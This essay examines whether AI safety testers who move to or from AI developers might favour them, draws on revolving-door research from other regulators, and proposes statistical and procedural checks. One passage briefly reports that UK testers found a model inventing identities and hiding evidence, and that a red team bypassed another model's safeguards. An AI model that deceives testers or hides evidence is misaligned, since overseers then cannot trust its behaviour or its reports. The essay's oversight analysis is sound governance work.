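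Elisabeth Kempf studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings. Her research, summarised in *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), suggests that the two motives can operate at different times. On average, analysts who later moved did not treat their future employers differently. But their ratings of those employers' securities began to get worse in their last year at Moody's, ProMarket reports. An official might therefore spend years building a reputation for accuracy and become biased only when a particular job becomes likely.

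*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studies bank supervisors using 34,064 careers collected from a professional networking website. It compares moves in and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. More supervisors left when enforcement was heavy, although the number joining rose by much more. If supervisors earned private jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at those times.

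Lucca and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with regulatory schooling. It is weaker evidence than the patent study because they could not match individual supervisors' decisions to the banks that hired them. Banks may simply need more people who understand regulators after a crackdown. The researchers accept that their test cannot rule out favours in individual cases. They also found that the median supervisor stayed six years, but those with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, so an agency can lose its most qualified people whether or not they favour anyone.

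### Which of these jobs resemble AI testing

| Field | Likely future employer | Baseline for judging bias |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Law firms that file applications | Other examiners, with nearly random assignment |
| Securities enforcement | Law firms that defend companies | Colleagues who stayed or went elsewhere |
| Credit ratings | The companies rated | Other agencies' ratings of the same companies |
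| Bank supervision | Banks and other private employers | Other states and years, but no individual decisions |
| AI testing | The developers tested | Another institute's test of the same model, if there is one |

Credit rating is the closest match in one important way, because the company an analyst rates is also a possible employer. Other agencies' ratings of the same company provide a benchmark, as a second AI institute's assessments could. But rating agencies are private businesses that have to keep the market's trust, so their analysts face pressures that civil servants do not.

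Like AI testers, patent examiners are public employees with technical training, but they work more independently. Their supervisors must review each decision but mostly approve it with little scrutiny, whereas a team usually tests an AI model. The gap between government and private pay is also smaller for examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. A leading AI researcher can earn several times her government salary by joining a developer, which strengthens the temptation to favour a future employer. But many testers could have worked for a developer from the start and chose not to. Most patent examiners come straight from university, so the study cannot show how officials treat former employers.

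SEC lawyers and bank supervisors have legal powers over companies, so their experience is more relevant to the EU's AI Office than to UK AISI or the US centre. An official with such powers can show she is tough by proposing a fine, while a tester without them has to show it through her findings.

The results for patents and securities cases may differ because few people notice a generous patent, while a tough case against a chief executive can build a lawyer's reputation. If so, AI testers may be toughest in published reports and most lenient in small decisions that nobody outside sees, such as accepting a developer's explanation for a strange result. This is a guess from two studies, but an institute could check it by comparing its published findings with its internal records.

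Research on AI policy itself has mostly looked at other routes of influence. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials choose to work on. The interviews are a useful record of what experts feared at the time, but they could not measure how often it happened. That year Araujo and colleagues also noted criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

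*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 written comments to US agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulation through public comments alone.

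The study did not cover private meetings, access to models or staff moves. Tran and colleagues also repeat the warning that a rule matching a company's wishes does not by itself establish capture, because officials may have reached the same view for good reasons. The same caution applies to testing, where a favourable result may mean only that the model behaved well.

### What UK AISI's critical findings can show

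UK AISI's work in 2026 has embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its testers found Anthropic's Mythos inventing identities and hiding evidence, and its red team got past the safeguards on a new OpenAI model within hours. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who held two of the institute's most senior posts for much of the year, had both worked at OpenAI.

These findings count against the crudest version of the worry, that a body with former OpenAI staff near the top would never criticise OpenAI. They are also what the display-of-skill theory predicts, since breaking a famous model is good for a tester's reputation. But they cannot show whether a tester with no industry ties would have found more, or described the same behaviour more harshly. An unflattering report may not hurt the company much either, because evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that it is very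 capable.

Counting an institute's adverse findings about each developer does not help much in testing whether its officials favour a past or future employer. Suppose an institute publishes 12 adverse findings from 40 tests of developer A's models, and six from 10 tests of developer B's. A has more findings, but B has the higher rate, at 60% compared with 30%. B's models may be worse, or the institute may have given them harder tests.

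Testers also have to put equal effort into each developer's models. If each attempt to break a model's safeguards has a 5% chance of success, a tester who makes 10 independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success, and a tester who makes 50 has a 92% chance. An institute could therefore make a developer look safer by stopping early, without misreporting anything.

Even when the tests are equal, a researcher needs to know what unbiased evaluators would have found. The next table gives invented rates of adverse findings for evaluators who used to work at developer A and for those who never did.

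| Evaluators | Tests of A's models | Tests of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Used to work for A | 60% | 68% |
| Never worked for A | 70% | 72% |

A's former staff are 10 points milder than their colleagues about A's models. They are also 4 points milder about other developers' models, perhaps because they have seen similar behaviour many times before, so only the remaining 6 points might reflect their connection with A. The patent study makes the same kind of correction by allowing for examiners who are generous to all firms.

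### How many evaluations a test would need

Suppose the true rate of adverse findings is 70% for evaluators without ties to a developer and 60% for those with ties. To find out how many evaluations would reveal the difference, a researcher first chooses how much error to accept. A 5% two-sided significance level means that, if there were no real difference, the study would wrongly report one in either direction 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the study would detect the real 10-point difference four times out of five. Those choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

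(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)² = about 353

The test would need about 355 comparable evaluations in each group, or 710 altogether (a common refinement of the calculation gives 356 per group). The US centre had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. At 50 comparable evaluations a year, an institute would need about 14 years to reach 710, and the models and tests would no longer be comparable by then.

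With only 20 evaluations in each group, a study would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the same 10-point difference. It could reliably detect only a gap of more than 40 points, such as a fall from 70% to below 30%. If an institute reviewed 40 past tests and found no significant bias, that would therefore be very weak evidence that no bias existed.

The number of tests needed could be higher still, because tests of the same model tend to give similar results. If each model undergoes five tests and the correlation between its results is 0.5, each group needs three times as many tests, or 1,065. Separating a 6-point bias towards one company from general leniency would take about 1,900 independent tests in each of the four cells in the table above.

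Given these numbers, researchers cannot wait for enough ordinary test reports to accumulate, but they may still be able to run an experiment in which different evaluators grade the same evidence.

### Better ways to check

An institute could have each record of a finished test graded by both a former employee of the developer and a colleague without ties to it. Suppose only the colleague reports a problem in 12% of the records, and only the former employee does in 2%. The 10-point gap is the same as before, but because both graders judge the same behaviour, about 110 records would be enough to detect it with the same power. The institute would need several graders of each kind, or it might mistake how strict one person is for the effect of having worked for the developer.

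Researchers can test evaluators for bias by assigning them old test records at random to regrade. Random assignment in live tests could give evaluators their former employers' models, which would conflict with the recusal rules, so a responsible institute would refuse. It can allow random assignment of old records because nothing depends on the new grades. However, graders have less reason to favour anyone when no release or reputation is at stake, so the experiment would be better at detecting bias from habit than bias from hope of a job.

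Graders should not know whose model they are assessing. Patent examiners see the filing firm's name, but an institute can remove the developer's name from its test records. Former employees may still recognise their old company's model from the way it writes, so the institute can ask each grader to guess the developer and then check whether grades differ when the guess is right.

Blind grading does not prevent bias in the choice of tests. For live evaluations, the institute should therefore fix the tests, the number of attempts and the definition of an adverse finding before it receives the model. It can then randomly assign evaluators who have no conflict of interest. If one team finds far fewer problems than another over several models, differences between the models they were assigned are an unlikely explanation.

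A repeat test by another institute would provide something like the benchmark that Cornaggia and colleagues got from other rating agencies. UK AISI and the US centre tested models together in late 2024, but a joint test is less useful here because the two teams can influence each other. The second institute should test the same version of the model, with the same access and number of attempts, before it sees the first result. Its staff should preferably have different backgrounds from the first institute's, because two institutes that recruit from the same few companies could agree and both miss the same problems.

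When two institutes disagree about a model, they should publish the disagreement even if nobody can resolve it. A report could give both sets of results and explain whether the institutes differed over what the model did or how much it mattered. An institute should also record any changes made after a developer comments on a draft, and who asked for them. Research on the SEC gives a reason to do so. The agency sends companies comment letters about their filings, and *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending a filing afterwards. The result came mainly from lawyers who had recently left the agency, which suggests that familiarity with former colleagues helped. Former SEC lawyers may also have been better at judging which questions needed an amendment.

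Since 2010, American law has required credit-rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate, and to review her earlier work. An institute could do the same at little expense. When a tester leaves for a developer, a colleague would regrade a sample of the work she did on that developer's models in her last year, the period in which Kempf found a decline. One review would seldom prove anything, but a tester who knows it will happen has a reason to be careful.

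### The halt in American publication

Outsiders can apply few of these checks to the US centre because it has stopped publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios about this on 26 June 2026, before the questions from Congress in August. He cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop and asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

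The letter points to one possible reason for the halt. On 2 June President Trump had ordered the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The order let the director of the National Security Agency, one of the two agencies, decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker.

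Some critics quoted by the Associated Press (AP) fear that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others believe that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

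No public evidence shows that a developer asked for the halt. OpenAI has called for more support for the centre, which suggests it does not want to weaken it, though a company could want a tester that is better funded but publishes less. A political decision to control the findings is at least as plausible an explanation, and it could have been made without involving any former developer employee.

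The loss of evidence is serious whatever the cause. The centre had published comparisons of Chinese models with American ones, including an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Researchers could examine these for signs that the centre treated American developers more gently. Publication also gave testers credit for finding problems, so if the display-of-skill theory is right, secrecy removes one of their reasons to be tough.

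The wording of the instruction would help show which explanation is right. Security would be a sufficient reason if the instruction covered only detailed cyber results. If it also covered harmless comparisons or general testing methods, security would explain less, and Congress should ask who wanted those withheld. Meanwhile, the centre could publish the number of tests completed for each developer and the share with adverse findings, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.
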